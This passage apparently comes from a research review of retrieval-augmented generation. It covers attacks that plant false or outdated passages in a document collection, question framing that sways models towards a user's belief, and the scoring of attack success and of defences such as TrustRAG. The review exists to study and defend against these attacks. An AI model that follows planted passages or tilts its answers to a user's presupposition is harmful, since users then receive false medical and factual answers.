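The content of the other passages matters. *Towards More Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of true passage. An "untouched" passage is the retriever's best match from the clean collection, which may be on topic without containing the answer. A "guiding" passage is written by a language model to support the correct answer. The adversarial passages came from the same procedure with the wrong answer substituted, so they differ from the guiding passages mainly in which answer they support.

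The models chose among the correct answer, one wrong answer and "I don't know". The table gives F1 scores on Natural Questions with a single passage. F1 combines a model's accuracy on the questions it attempted with its accuracy on all questions.

| Model | No passage | Untouched | Guiding | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95 | 90 | 98 | 60 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 94 | 73 | 98 | 35 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93 | 71 | 94 | 59 |
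| Llama 3 8B | 81 | 77 | 96 | 37 |

Even true passages lowered the scores if they were merely the best match in the collection, often because the model declined to answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave no wrong answers with an untouched passage, but it attempted only 55% of the questions.

The last column does not show a similar difference. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet score almost the same with an adversarial passage, but GPT-4o answered 36% of the questions incorrectly and Claude 16%, because Claude said "I don't know" much more often. For a medical question, that difference may matter more than the score.

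Su and colleagues then mixed the passages. With ten passages in the context, performance fell as the number of adversarial ones rose from one to five. Adding more untouched passages alongside a single adversarial one barely improved the scores. Guiding passages did offset the damage, and they helped most when there were many adversarial passages.

This is probably because ordinary passages often don't address the disputed point. For a question about how many episodes the fourth season of the television series *Chicago Fire* has, the best match in the clean collection was a note about audience ratings. If a context held nine passages like that and one false passage, only the false one would contain an answer.

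Su and colleagues suggest that the number of adversarial passages matters more than their share of the context. Their dilution test supports this, since the scores hardly changed when the share fell and the number stayed at one. But the other passages in that test often lacked the answer. In the pools of Amirshahi and colleagues, two false passages did almost no damage when eight others supported the right answer. It may be more useful to count the passages that support each answer and leave out those that support neither.

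A language model wrote the guiding passages to answer the exact question, and a real collection may contain nothing so direct. The recovery they produce is therefore closer to a best case than to what retrieved passages would produce.

The prompt also affects the result. When Su and colleagues told GPT-4o to judge whether the context was misleading, its score with an adversarial passage rose from 60 to 86. When they told it to trust the context, the score fell to 26. GPT-3.5 did worse with the sceptical prompt, dropping from 49 to 37. The sceptical prompt also added answer options for rejecting the context, so the instruction may not be the only cause of GPT-4o's gain. Still, the same passage can look nearly harmless or very dangerous depending on the prompt, so researchers should report the prompt with any measure of a document's influence.

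### What a single-document context exaggerates

Testing with a single document overstates how often a false page would determine the answer when good evidence is also available. On general health questions with consistent wording, GPT-4.1's alignment was 1.7% with a Liar page alone, about 40% to 45% when a helpful page was added, and 100% with two Liar passages and eight helpful ones.

Testing a document alone in the context also exaggerates the differences between attacks. GPT-4.1 scored between 4.4% and 62.9% on neutral general health questions, depending on which of the six kinds of adversarial document was in the context. When eight helpful passages were included too, it scored 100% with all six kinds. A ranking of attacks by their effect in isolation therefore matters most for questions with little good evidence.

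The benefit of a helpful page is exaggerated in the same way. It brought GPT-4.1 to 98.2% when nothing else in the context contradicted it, but a collection with false pages won't always provide such a context.

But the single-document figure is sometimes about right. If a topic is obscure and the retriever finds only loosely related passages, the dilution results suggest that a false page does nearly as much harm among them as alone. The figure may also be close if an attacker plants enough pages to fill most of the context, as the eight Liar passages did. A researcher can tell which case applies by running a sample of real questions through the system's retriever and counting how many passages support the accepted answer.

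### Which models these figures describe

Most of these numbers come from models that are now at least one generation old. Park and Lee tested open models from 2023 and early 2024, along with GPT-4o-mini from July 2024. Su and colleagues tested models from 2024. The newest model in the health study is GPT-5, released in August 2025, but it was used only in the single-document test. The results for pairs and for pools of ten passages all come from GPT-4.1, released earlier in 2025.

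*Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) reports how GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, responded to outdated documents. Without documents, the model answered 92% to 100% of questions correctly, depending on the field. In medicine, outdated documents led it to the outdated answer in 74 of 83 cases (89%). The rate was much lower in law, at 12 of 46. It was 2 of 18 in code and 2 of 15 in policy, which are too few cases to rank those two fields.

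The medical result suggests that knowing the right answer still doesn't reliably stop a newer model from following a document that contradicts it. Outdated documents are a special case, though, because medical advice changes and a model often has good reason to prefer a document to what it learned in training. It may have less reason to prefer a page that was never true.

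## Varying how the question is framed

People often ask a health question with an answer already in mind. They may repeat what a doctor told them or mention a rumour they doubt. A language model may then lean towards the answer they seem to expect. To measure this, Amirshahi and colleagues worded each of their health questions in three ways and paired every version with the same documents.

### Three versions of each question

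The neutral version is the original question, such as "Can dupixent treat eczema?" Two fixed templates produce the other versions. The doctor template begins "My doctor told me that Dupixent can treat eczema" and asks for more information on how it works. The doubt template is "I've heard that Dupixent can treat eczema. I don't believe that. Right?" Since Dupixent does treat eczema, the doctor template is consistent with the truth and the doubt template is inconsistent with it. For a treatment that doesn't work, the reverse is true.

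These are GPT-4.1's alignment rates on the general health questions:

| Document in the context | Consistent | Neutral | Inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 88.9% | 66.7% |
| Helpful | 97.4% | 98.2% | 93.0% |
| Harmful | 50.9% | 37.7% | 32.6% |
| Liar | 1.7% | 4.4% | 1.7% |

With no document, alignment was 26 points lower with the inconsistent wording than with the consistent one, a difference of 7 questions out of 27. The gap was only 4 points with a helpful page, and there was none with a Liar page. Alignment was already close to 100% with a helpful page and close to 0% with a Liar page, so these results don't show that a clear document, true or false, makes the wording unimportant. With a Liar page and the neutral wording, GPT-4.1 gave the accepted answer in only 10 of 229 cases, so a misleading question could hardly lower that number further.

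Comparing odds (the number of right answers for each wrong one) partly corrects for this. With a helpful page, GPT-4.1 gave 223 right answers and 6 wrong ones when the wording was consistent, and 213 right and 16 wrong when it was inconsistent. The odds fell from 37 to 13, a factor of 2.8. With a harmful page, right answers fell from 89 to 57 out of 175, which reduced the odds by a factor of 2.1. So the effect of framing looks four times as large with a harmful page in percentage points, but slightly larger with a helpful page in odds.

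Percentage points better measure how many users would get a wrong answer, while odds are better for comparing how strongly the wording affects the model in different contexts. Neither is very informative for the Liar pages, where the consistent and inconsistent wordings each produced 4 right answers.

The same problem affects the pools of ten passages. Amirshahi and colleagues conclude that framing matters less once helpful passages dominate the context, but many of those results are at 100%, where a moderate effect would not show. A better test would use contexts where the neutral wording gives about 50% alignment, so the score could rise or fall.

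### Exceptions to the reported order

Amirshahi and colleagues report that alignment is highest with consistent wording, lower with neutral wording and lowest with inconsistent wording, and that this order is the same across models and datasets. However, their single-document test covers six models, two sets of questions and nine contexts (no document or one of eight kinds), and their tables show the full order in only 54 of the 108 combinations. If wording made no difference, chance would produce this order in about 18, so the tendency is real but has many exceptions.

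Comparing only the two framed versions gives a clearer result. Alignment was higher with the consistent wording in 77 combinations, equal in 4 and lower in 27. Claude 3.5 Haiku accounts for 13 of the 27 reversals. On the COVID-19 questions, its alignment was higher with the inconsistent wording for all eight kinds of document.

GPT-5 accounts for another seven. With a Rewriter page on COVID-19, its alignment was 84.0% with consistent wording, 90.7% with neutral wording and 91.2% with inconsistent wording. The reversal was larger with a helpful page, at 86.0%, 94.8% and 95.8%. GPT-5 therefore gave more wrong answers when the user and the page were both right than when the user contradicted the page. The 95% confidence intervals for the two framed versions don't overlap, but they are about as narrow as 193 independent answers would produce. The answers come from 22 questions with up to ten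 pages each, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

DeepSeek-R1 showed a different pattern. With an FSAP-IntraQ page on COVID-19, its alignment was 66.4% with consistent wording and 28.5% with each of the other two wordings. If the model simply leaned towards the user's apparent belief, its alignment should have been lowest with the inconsistent wording. It wasn't, even though 28.5% left room for it to fall.

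In the single-document results, the lowest alignment for any of the six models on either set of questions was 84.3% when the page was helpful and the wording inconsistent. These results don't support another claim by Amirshahi and colleagues, that misleading questions often overwhelm the corrective effect of helpful documents.

### What else the templates change

The two framed versions of the Dupixent question differ in more than the answer they suggest. One cites a doctor, the other cites something the user heard, and only one expresses doubt. One also requests an explanation, while the other requests confirmation. A model asked how a treatment works might describe its supposed mechanism without judging whether it works, and a classifier would probably count that answer as support for the treatment.

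Swapping the templates according to the truth removes part of this problem, but only if the collection has equal numbers of treatments that work and treatments that don't. Each template is then the consistent version half of the time, so any general advantage of one template cancels out.

Suppose that 4 of 20 treatments work, and that a hypothetical model answers 90% of questions correctly with the doctor template and 80% with the doubt template, whether or not the treatment works. The consistent version uses the doctor template for 4 treatments and the doubt template for 16, which gives an alignment of 82%. The inconsistent version swaps the templates and gives 88%. Inconsistent wording seems to help, even though this model's accuracy doesn't depend on whether the user is right. An imbalance like this might explain Claude's reversed results on COVID-19. The tables combine both kinds of treatment,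 so a simple check would be to report results separately for treatments that work and those that don't.

Even in a balanced collection, the templates can't show which of their ingredients influences the model. A crossed design can, because it varies each ingredient separately and includes every combination:

| Speaker and request | Claims that it works | Claims that it doesn't work |
|---|---|---|
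| Doctor, verdict | "My doctor says Dupixent treats eczema. Is that true?" | "My doctor says Dupixent doesn't treat eczema. Is that true?" |
| Doctor, explanation | "My doctor says Dupixent treats eczema. Can you explain why?" | "My doctor says Dupixent doesn't treat eczema. Can you explain why?" |
| User, verdict | "I think Dupixent treats eczema. Is that true?" | "I think Dupixent doesn't treat eczema. Is that true?" |
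| User, explanation | "I think Dupixent treats eczema. Can you explain why?" | "I think Dupixent doesn't treat eczema. Can you explain why?" |

Comparing the two columns shows the effect of the claim when the speaker and the request stay the same. If that effect is larger in the doctor's rows than in the user's rows, the model gives extra weight to a doctor's opinion. If it is larger when the user wants an explanation, part of the apparent agreement with the user comes from the kind of question. Adding "I don't believe it" to each of the doctor's versions would separate the user's doubt from the source of the claim. Testing the eight versions in the table and the neutral question would require three times as many answers as the three versions in the health study.

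Several later studies use parts of this design. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (Yun, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) keeps the speaker and the request fixed and reverses only the claim. In one pair of prompts, a doctor says that a treatment "will work" or "won't work", and the user then asks the model for its opinion. Other pairs replace the doctor with a friend, a family member, online testimonials or an AI system.

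The request still changes between prompts in *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025), although none includes a doctor or an expression of doubt. The prompt with a false assumption is "Why is it harmful to eat watermelon seeds?", and the one with a true assumption is about what happens to the seeds in the digestive system.

In *Beyond Semantic Relevance*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) control this more closely. They instruct a language model to insert a false belief into a question but keep its subject, question word and correct answer. For example, "How tall is Mount Everest?" becomes "As the shortest peak in the entire Himalayan range, how tall is Mount Everest?"

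Versions of a question can also differ in tone. *Out of Style* (2025) measures the formality of questions with a trained classifier, their readability with the Flesch formula, and their politeness with a model that sorts text into four levels. A researcher could run the same measures on the templates before the experiment and rewrite any that differ too much from the others.

### Disagreement without any change in wording

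A model can also give different answers to exactly the same question, because most systems choose words partly at random. Researchers need to measure this variation in a framing experiment, or they will mistake it for an effect of the wording.

Yun and colleagues varied the question's framing in tests of eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave each model clinical trial abstracts, about five per medical review on average, with either a positive question such as "Does X work for Y?" or a negative one such as "Does X not work for Y?" Another model recorded whether each answer described the outcome with the treatment as higher, lower, the same or uncertain.

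The two answers agreed for 72.0% of the positive and negative pairs. When the models received the positive question twice, their answers agreed 76.2% of the time, so framing added only about 4 of the 28 percentage points of disagreement. This effect is small but statistically clear. It was larger in conversations of four turns, in which the user repeatedly argued for one side. There, the answers agreed 70.7% of the time for opposite framings and 78.4% of the time for repeats of the same one.

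The baseline repeats only the positive questions. If negative questions produce more variable answers than positive ones, some of the gap comes from that variability rather than from the change of direction. Repeating the negative questions too would show whether they do. The study also measures whether two answers agree, not whether either is right, so its figures can't be compared directly with alignment rates.

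Many of the differences between framings in the health study are under 5 points. Repeating each version several times and using more questions would show which differences are more than random variation.

### Sending the wording to the retriever

In all of these results, the documents stay the same when the wording changes. This seems to be true even of the test in which Amirshahi and colleagues let a reranker choose ten passages from a mixture of true and false ones, because they describe forming one pool for each question and then combining it with each of the three versions. GPT-4.1's alignment on general health questions was 17.3% with consistent wording, 13.0% with neutral wording and 4.3% with inconsistent wording. Those differences come from the generator alone. In a working system, the wording can also affect which documents the retriever returns.

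*Evaluating Large Language Models for Health-related Queries with Presuppositions* (2023) tested models with questions about health claims, varying the presupposition in each question from none to strong. On true claims, the answers were factually accurate 66% of the time for InstructGPT, 72% for ChatGPT, 80% for GPT-4 and 87% for Bing Copilot. Copilot searched the web, so a presupposition could affect both its search and its answer. Comparing Copilot with the other systems can't separate these effects, because the systems differ in more than search.

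#### Extra words and spelling mistakes

Perçin and colleagues measured retrieval and generation separately. They used GPT-4o to make questions more formal, add redundant information, or make them more ambiguous, and they also inserted typing errors. These changes were not meant to alter what the user wanted to know. The table shows recall at five, the percentage of relevant passages that appeared among the top five results. BGE is a dense retriever, and this version of BM25 searches only the text of each document.

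| Questions and retriever | Original | Formal | Redundant | Ambiguous | Errors in 25% of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, BGE | 65 | 62 | 55 | 52 | 34 |
| General knowledge, BM25 | 36 | 33 | 24 | 24 | 17 |
| Biomedical, BGE | 36 | 35 | 33 | 30 | 28 |
| Biomedical, BM25 | 45 | 38 | 25 | 33 | 30 |

The redundant versions most resemble the framing templates, since both surround the question with words that don't help to answer it. In one example, a short question about the dates of the Cannes Film Festival became a long sentence about cinema, filmmakers and the city. BM25 can then rank passages about any of those topics higher. On the biomedical questions, BM25's recall fell by 20 points and BGE's by only 3.

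A framing template could therefore change the retrieved pages by adding words, whatever answer it suggests. To measure the effect of the presupposition, a researcher needs a control with similar words and no suggested answer, such as "My doctor mentioned Dupixent. Can it treat eczema?" Liu and colleagues also add an unrelated sentence to the question in one version, for example one about the eyes of the mantis shrimp, which could serve as another control.

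#### Tracing the change to search or generation

A change in retrieval doesn't always change the answer. Perçin and colleagues measured how much each rewrite of a question changed recall, the generator's answers when it received only correct documents, and the full system's answers. For BGE combined with Llama 3.1 8B on the general-knowledge questions, changes in the system's answers had a correlation of 0.27 to 0.40 with changes in recall, depending on the kind of rewrite, but only 0.03 to 0.15 with changes in the generator's answers from correct documents. This suggests that the rewrites affected the system's answers mainly through retrieval.

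On the biomedical questions, redundant wording produced the opposite pattern. The correlation was 0.05 with retrieval and 0.35 with the generator. The same kind of rewrite can therefore affect results mainly through retrieval on one set of questions and mainly through the generator on another.

These correlations are weak, though. Even the highest, 0.40, accounts for only 16% of the variation in the system's answers. Recall is also a poor measure for misinformation, because it counts only the relevant passages. If a biased question added three harmful pages to the results and kept all the relevant ones, recall would stay the same.

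Other results suggest that retrieval can make a system more sensitive to wording. *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (2026) compares answers to original and rewritten questions, with and without retrieved documents. For the model QwQ-32B on Natural Questions, the answers were less similar with retrieval for all seven kinds of rewrite. For formal rewrites, retrieval lowered similarity from 0.63 to 0.36. On two other question sets, the differences were smaller, and retrieval sometimes made answers more similar. The drop in similarity probably occurred because the rewritten questions retrieved different passages, but similarity scores for answers can't confirm this.

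#### Presuppositions

The studies of formal tone and redundant wording don't test whether a false belief in a question makes a retriever return pages that support it. The closest evidence is from Tang and colleagues, who found that search results followed the political slant of a question.

Liu and colleagues argue that the same thing happens with factual errors. Their example is a user who asks how shark cartilage stops tumours. A retriever that looks for similar text may return pages that promote shark cartilage as a cancer cure, because those pages match the question's false assumption.

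To train a reranker against this, they retrieved documents separately for the original question and for each biased version. A model then tried to answer every biased version from each document. A document's score was the share of versions that the model answered correctly:

$$s_d=\frac{\text{biased versions answered correctly with document }d}{\text{all biased versions}}$$

Liu and colleagues trained the reranker to prefer documents with high scores. As negative examples, they used documents that the biased questions had retrieved and that scored zero. A score of zero shows only that the model never answered correctly from a document, which is not enough to support their description of these documents as reinforcing the user's bias. A question that wrongly calls the *Mona Lisa* a portrait by Michelangelo might retrieve a page about Michelangelo's sculptures, which neither supports the false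 belief nor corrects it. To show that biased questions retrieve pages that confirm the bias, a researcher would have to classify what each page claims.

In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) did label every document this way. They built small fictional worlds, each with 19 to 29 short documents, a question and a known answer. Language models searched these documents by keyword and chose which ones to open. In some trials, the user first suggested a wrong answer.

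The table compares trials with and without this suggestion. The second column shows how much accuracy fell, and the third shows how much less often the search returned at least one document that supported the correct answer and contradicted the suggestion. Both are in percentage points, and negative numbers are small improvements. Xiao and Yu excluded a tenth model, Fable 5, from this comparison because of missing responses.

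| Model | Fall in accuracy | Fall in finding contrary evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | -1.0 | 0.0 |
| Sonnet 5 | -2.0 | -1.0 |
| Opus 5 | -2.0 | -2.0 |

The wrong suggestion made the two GPT-5.6 models much less likely to find contrary evidence, so much of their loss probably came from the search. MiniMax M2.5, GLM-5 and Haiku 4.5 found such evidence as often as before but still lost 15 to 22 points. They must have either not opened the documents or opened them and still answered wrongly. A test with fixed documents would not have revealed the GPT-5.6 models' search failures, and a test of retrieval alone would not have revealed any effect on the other three.

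These models wrote their own search queries, whereas a simple RAG system may pass the user's question straight to the retriever. The searches may have failed because the models looked for support for the user's suggestion, or just because they copied the suggested name into their queries, which would favour documents containing that name in a keyword search. Xiao and Yu could distinguish between these explanations by having the user mention the same name without suggesting that it was the answer.

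They also tried instructions that told the models to look for contrary evidence or read both sides. In some cases the models opened more contrary documents and became less accurate, and in others they became more accurate with little change in what they opened.

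## Scoring answers and tracing them to documents

Every rate reported so far depends on a rule for what counts as a wrong answer, and different rules can give different rates for the same answers. To trace a wrong answer to a document, a researcher also has to change the context and check whether the answer changes.

### Three scoring rules

The simplest scoring rule searches the model's answer for the target, the wrong answer the attacker wanted. Another rule has a language model, called a judge, decide whether the model's answer endorses the target. Amirshahi and colleagues used the stance rule, which ignores the target and checks whether the model's answer supports the accepted answer.

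In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong use a question about the lead singer of the band Staind as an example. The accepted answer is Aaron Lewis and the target is Mike Mushok. The first answer in this table comes from their experiments, and the others are invented.

| Answer | Contains the target | Endorses the target | Supports the accepted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The lead singer of Staind is Mike Mushok." | Yes | Yes | No |
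| "One passage names Mike Mushok, but the singer is Aaron Lewis." | Yes | No | Yes |
| "It is either Aaron Lewis or Mike Mushok." | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| "I don't know." | No | No | No |
| "Fred Durst." | No | No | No |

The string rule takes little compute and always gives the same result, but it counts the second answer as a successful attack. It also needs a distinctive target. It would be useless for the Dupixent question, where the target is "no", because those two letters also occur in "known" and "diagnosis".

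The stance rule suits yes-or-no questions, but it lowers the score as much for "I don't know" as for a false claim. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which often declined to answer in the tests by Su and colleagues, would look worse under this rule than under the endorsement rule. Reporting refusals separately avoids the problem.

Some researchers narrow the string rule, so that an attack succeeds only if the answer contains the target and does not contain the accepted answer. *PURPOSE* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows two ways this fails. For a question about when the first underwater cable was laid beneath the English Channel, the accepted answer was 1850 and the target was 1851. The system answered that both were correct, depending on the meaning of "laid", and the attack counted as a failure because the answer contained 1850. For another question, the accepted answer was "midpiece" and the target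 was "head and midpiece". Any answer containing that target also contains the accepted answer, so no attack could count as a success.

Wang and colleagues instead had a judge decide whether each answer supported only the accepted answer, only the target, both or neither. Counting "both" answers as successes made little difference in a plain RAG system. With DeepSeek-V3.2 answering Natural Questions, their attack succeeded for 82% of questions either way. In a system that has several copies of the model debate the passages, counting "both" answers raised the success rate from 39% to 64%. Systems built to reconcile conflicting passages produce many hedged answers, so a success rate for such a system means little without the rule for counting those answers.

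Using a judge also doesn't guarantee that the score measures whether the model endorses the attacker's answer. *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (2026) uses a judge instead of exact string matching to recognise different wordings, but it still counts an attack as successful if the response includes the attacker's answer, even without endorsing it.

### Four answers to each question

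Scoring is harder when a researcher tests a defence, because the defence may change how the system words its answers as well as what it concludes. Dahal and Xiong tested defences on 100 questions from Natural Questions and 100 from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia passages. They planted passages from the PoisonedRAG attack and used Llama 3 8B as the generator. For every question they saved four answers, one for each combination of clean or poisoned retrieval and defence off or on. They kept the question, target, model and decoding settings the same across all four.

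One defence was their adaptation of TrustRAG, which filters out suspicious passages and then has the model reconcile the rest with what it learned in training. With one planted passage per question, these are the numbers of HotpotQA answers, out of 100, that contained the target:

| | No defence | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Clean retrieval | 17 | 29 |
| Poisoned retrieval | 60 | 60 |

Under poisoning, TrustRAG removed the target from 20 answers and introduced it into 20 others. The number of answers containing the target therefore stayed at 60, although the defence changed which questions were affected.

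Dahal and Xiong summarise such results with three quantities. Let $r$ be the share of answers that contain the target, with $c$ or $p$ for clean or poisoned retrieval and 0 or 1 for the defence off or on. Under poisoned retrieval, $P$ is the share of questions where the defence removes the target and $J$ is the share where it introduces it. The net reduction $N$, the clean-target change $H$ and their sum $\Gamma$ are

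$$N=P-J=r_{p0}-r_{p1},\qquad H=r_{c1}-r_{c0},\qquad \Gamma=N+H$$

For TrustRAG, $N$ is 20 − 20 = 0 points, $H$ is 29 − 17 = 12 and $\Gamma$ is 12.

Counting only prevented attacks would credit TrustRAG with stopping 20 of 60. *InceptionRAG* (2026) uses a measure with this limitation. To save computation, it runs each defence only on attacks that succeeded without one, then reports the share that still succeed. For the HotpotQA questions, that share would be 40 of 60, and the data would omit the 20 introduced targets.

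The sum $\Gamma$ can also mislead, because it adds $N$, for which higher is better, to $H$, for which higher is worse. $\Gamma$ measures how much the defence shrinks the increase caused by poisoning. Poisoning raised the number of answers containing the target by 43 without TrustRAG (from 17 to 60) and by 31 with it (from 29 to 60). The increase shrank only because the target appeared in more answers based on clean documents. Dahal and Xiong therefore advise reporting $N$, $H$ and the poisoned rate alongside $\Gamma$.

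These results depend on the number of planted passages. With five per question, TrustRAG removed the target from 65 HotpotQA answers and introduced it into one, reducing the number of answers containing the target from 96 to 32.

### What the strings concealed

Dahal and Xiong then read all 40 pairs of answers in which TrustRAG had removed or introduced the target. They confirmed 16 of the 20 preventions but only 6 of the 20 introductions. In the other 14 introductions, the answer mentioned the target while questioning or rejecting the poisoned evidence. TrustRAG's answers are long, with a median of about 170 words on a separate set of clean questions, which leaves room for such mentions. Length may also explain part of the increase from 17 to 29 with clean retrieval.

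They also had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each answer endorsed the target. Under poisoned retrieval, endorsements fell from 35 of 100 without TrustRAG to 11 with it. The judge rated another 9 answers uncertain without TrustRAG and 10 with it. Even if all 10 uncertain answers with TrustRAG were endorsements, the total would be 21, well below 35.

That fall of 24 is larger than the net improvement of 10 (16 − 6) found by hand review. One likely reason is that the review covered only questions where the string label had changed. For 40 other questions, the target appeared in the answers both with and without the defence, and the defence may have changed some of those answers from endorsing the target to rejecting it.

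The choice of scoring rule also changed which defence looked better. KeywordAgg, adapted from the RobustRAG defence, has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers. On Natural Questions with one planted passage, the target appeared in 42 answers with KeywordAgg and 46 with TrustRAG, but the judge found 20 endorsements with KeywordAgg and 7 with TrustRAG.

A plain instruction to be cautious about unreliable evidence worsened the results under both scoring rules. On HotpotQA, it raised the number of answers containing the target from 60 to 72 and the number endorsing it from 35 to 61. Su and colleagues found that a sceptical prompt worsened GPT-3.5's results but improved GPT-4o's, so the effect may depend on the model.

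Answers can have a low endorsement rate without being useful. On 200 clean HotpotQA questions, the judge couldn't classify 147 of TrustRAG's answers as correct or incorrect, compared with 80 answers when there was no defence. TrustRAG may have reduced endorsement partly by making answers vaguer.

All of these checks require the researcher to save the complete answers. An early version of Dahal and Xiong's software kept only the first line of KeywordAgg's answers, and the target appeared in 23 of them. After they recovered the full text, they found it in 60.

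### Checking the judge against people

Researchers often report a judge's reliability as Cohen's kappa, which corrects the rate of agreement between two raters for the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at random but kept their own proportion of each label. In *ToxicRAG*, a model judge and the majority of three researchers agreed on 96 of 100 attacks on Natural Questions. The judge counted 71 successes and the researchers 73, so the agreement expected by chance is about 60% and kappa is 0.90. Across three question sets, the judge wrongly counted 8 of 300 attacks as successes and missed 7 real successes, so its errors barely affected the overall success rate.

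Dahal and Xiong checked 100 answers themselves without knowing which defence had produced them. The judge's verdict was uncertain for 26 of the 95 answers that had a target. Its verdicts matched theirs on 64 of the other 69, for a kappa of 0.74. Agreement on whether the answer was correct was lower, with a kappa of only 0.40. They deliberately included many difficult cases, so agreement on ordinary answers is probably higher.

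The health study has no such comparison. Amirshahi and colleagues classified the stance of every answer with Gemini 2.0 Flash, then reclassified them all with GPT-4o-mini. The kappas, 0.90 for the COVID-19 questions and 0.82 for general health, measure agreement between the two models. The models would also agree if both mistook an explanation of how a treatment supposedly works for support of it. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) describes agreement between automated judges as corroborating evidence rather than independent human validation. Amirshahi and colleagues call for human checks in future work.

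Human labellers also disagree. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) tests whether models give in when users challenge their answers. Two people labelled 30 responses with a kappa of 0.395, while kappas between a person and the model judge ranged from 0.405 to 0.469. Most of the disagreement was over whether a model had partly given in, so a clearer definition of that category might help more than a better judge.

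Overall agreement can also hide errors that favour one system. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, express the expected attack success rate (ASR) in terms of the true rate $\alpha$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}]=\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

TPR is the share of real successes that the judge counts, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In their example, attacks on two systems each actually succeed half the time, and the judge labels 80% of each system's answers correctly, but the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge has a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on one system, and 90% and 30% on the other.

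String matching has this flaw when a defence produces long answers that discuss the target and reject it. Its false-positive rate rises when the defence is on, which makes the defence look worse than it is. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's accuracy separately for each system and attack. With good estimates of both error rates, a researcher can also rearrange the formula to recover the true rate:

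$$\alpha=\frac{\text{ASR}-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

In the example, this gives 50% for both systems.

Such corrections matter most when successes are rare. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) applies eight evaluators to the same 1,040 responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model break its safety rules. All eight agreed on 928 responses, but the attack success rates they gave ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%.

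### Removing the planted passages

To find out whether planted passages caused an answer, Dahal and Xiong deleted them, left the rest of the context unchanged and had the model answer again. If the target no longer appeared, they classed the original answer as dependent on the planted text. They also tested the model with each planted passage as the only context. The counts below are out of 100 questions and use the string rule.

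| | HotpotQA, 1 planted | HotpotQA, 5 planted | Natural Questions, 1 planted | Natural Questions, 5 planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target appears with poisoned retrieval | 60 | 96 | 64 | 92 |
| And did not appear with clean retrieval | 46 | 79 | 62 | 90 |
| And disappears after removal | 45 | 74 | 60 | 87 |
| One planted passage alone is enough | 57 of 60 | 96 of 96 | 60 of 64 | 91 of 92 |

On HotpotQA with one planted passage, 14 of the 60 targets also appeared with clean retrieval, so the plain success rate overstated the attack's effect. Removing the planted passage eliminated nearly all the other targets.

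Researchers learn different things from deleting passages and from testing each one alone. If two planted passages would each mislead the model, deleting either one leaves the answer unchanged, so a researcher who deleted one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. Deleting both together avoids this mistake, and testing each alone shows whether one would have been enough.

The context held only five passages, so the five planted for each HotpotQA question filled it and left no room for genuine ones. Deleting the planted passages left the model with no documents. When Dahal and Xiong allowed ten passages into the context, 64 new targets appeared, and 62 of them disappeared after they deleted the planted passages. This is stronger evidence because the model still had genuine passages to answer from.

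Even then, removal can miss the harm a false page does by pushing out a true one, because it leaves a gap that a real retriever would have filled. Suppose the false Dupixent page displaces the hospital's page and the system answers no. After the false page is deleted, the remaining passages may not mention eczema, and the model may guess no again. Because the answer stays the same, the false page would seem to have had no effect, even though planting it caused the error. Comparing this answer with the one from clean retrieval would reveal the effect.

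In the HotpotQA test with one planted passage, at most one of the 46 new targets fits that description. But the string rule counts only errors that contain the target, so these figures would exclude cases where a model lost its best evidence and gave some other wrong answer.

Dahal and Xiong also recorded whether the passages that HotpotQA marks as necessary were still in the context. The target appeared in 10 of 21 answers (48%) when all of them were there, 31 of 57 (54%) when some were, and 19 of 22 (86%) when none were. False passages may succeed more easily without good evidence to contradict them, or questions with missing evidence may be harder to begin with. Removal can't separate these explanations, but adding the missing passages back and asking again would.

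Removing an adversarial passage also shortens the context and changes the position of the remaining passages, and some answers vary from run to run even with the same prompt. Deleting a genuine passage of similar length, and repeating the original prompt, would show how often answers change for these reasons.

### Passages that mislead only together

Some false answers might require both a planted passage and a genuine one. For example, a genuine passage might correctly name a film's director while a planted one gives that director a false birthplace. Neither passage alone would answer a question about where the film's director was born.

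Dahal and Xiong tested this on 311 HotpotQA questions by comparing answers from the full context with answers after removing the planted passage, the genuine passage it was meant to combine with, or both. They counted a case as strict only if the target appeared with the full context but not after any of the three removals.

With Llama 3 8B, the target appeared in 27 answers, but only 7 cases were strict. In 17 of the 27, the planted passage was enough alone, even though it was designed to work in combination. There were 2 strict cases with a different retriever and none with the larger Llama 3.1 70B.

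The retriever found both passages for only 149 of the 311 questions. If strict cases are possible only when both are present, the rate is 7 in 149, or about 5%, rather than 2% of the full set. Both rates are low, but the 2% rate combines how often the retriever finds both passages with how the model responds when it has them.

TrustRAG stopped 6 of the 7 strict cases. But across all 311 questions, the number of answers containing the target rose from 27 to 37, because the defence removed it from 10 answers and introduced it into 20. These counts come from string matching, so in some of those 20 answers the target may again be mentioned but rejected.

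### 175 answers to 27 questions

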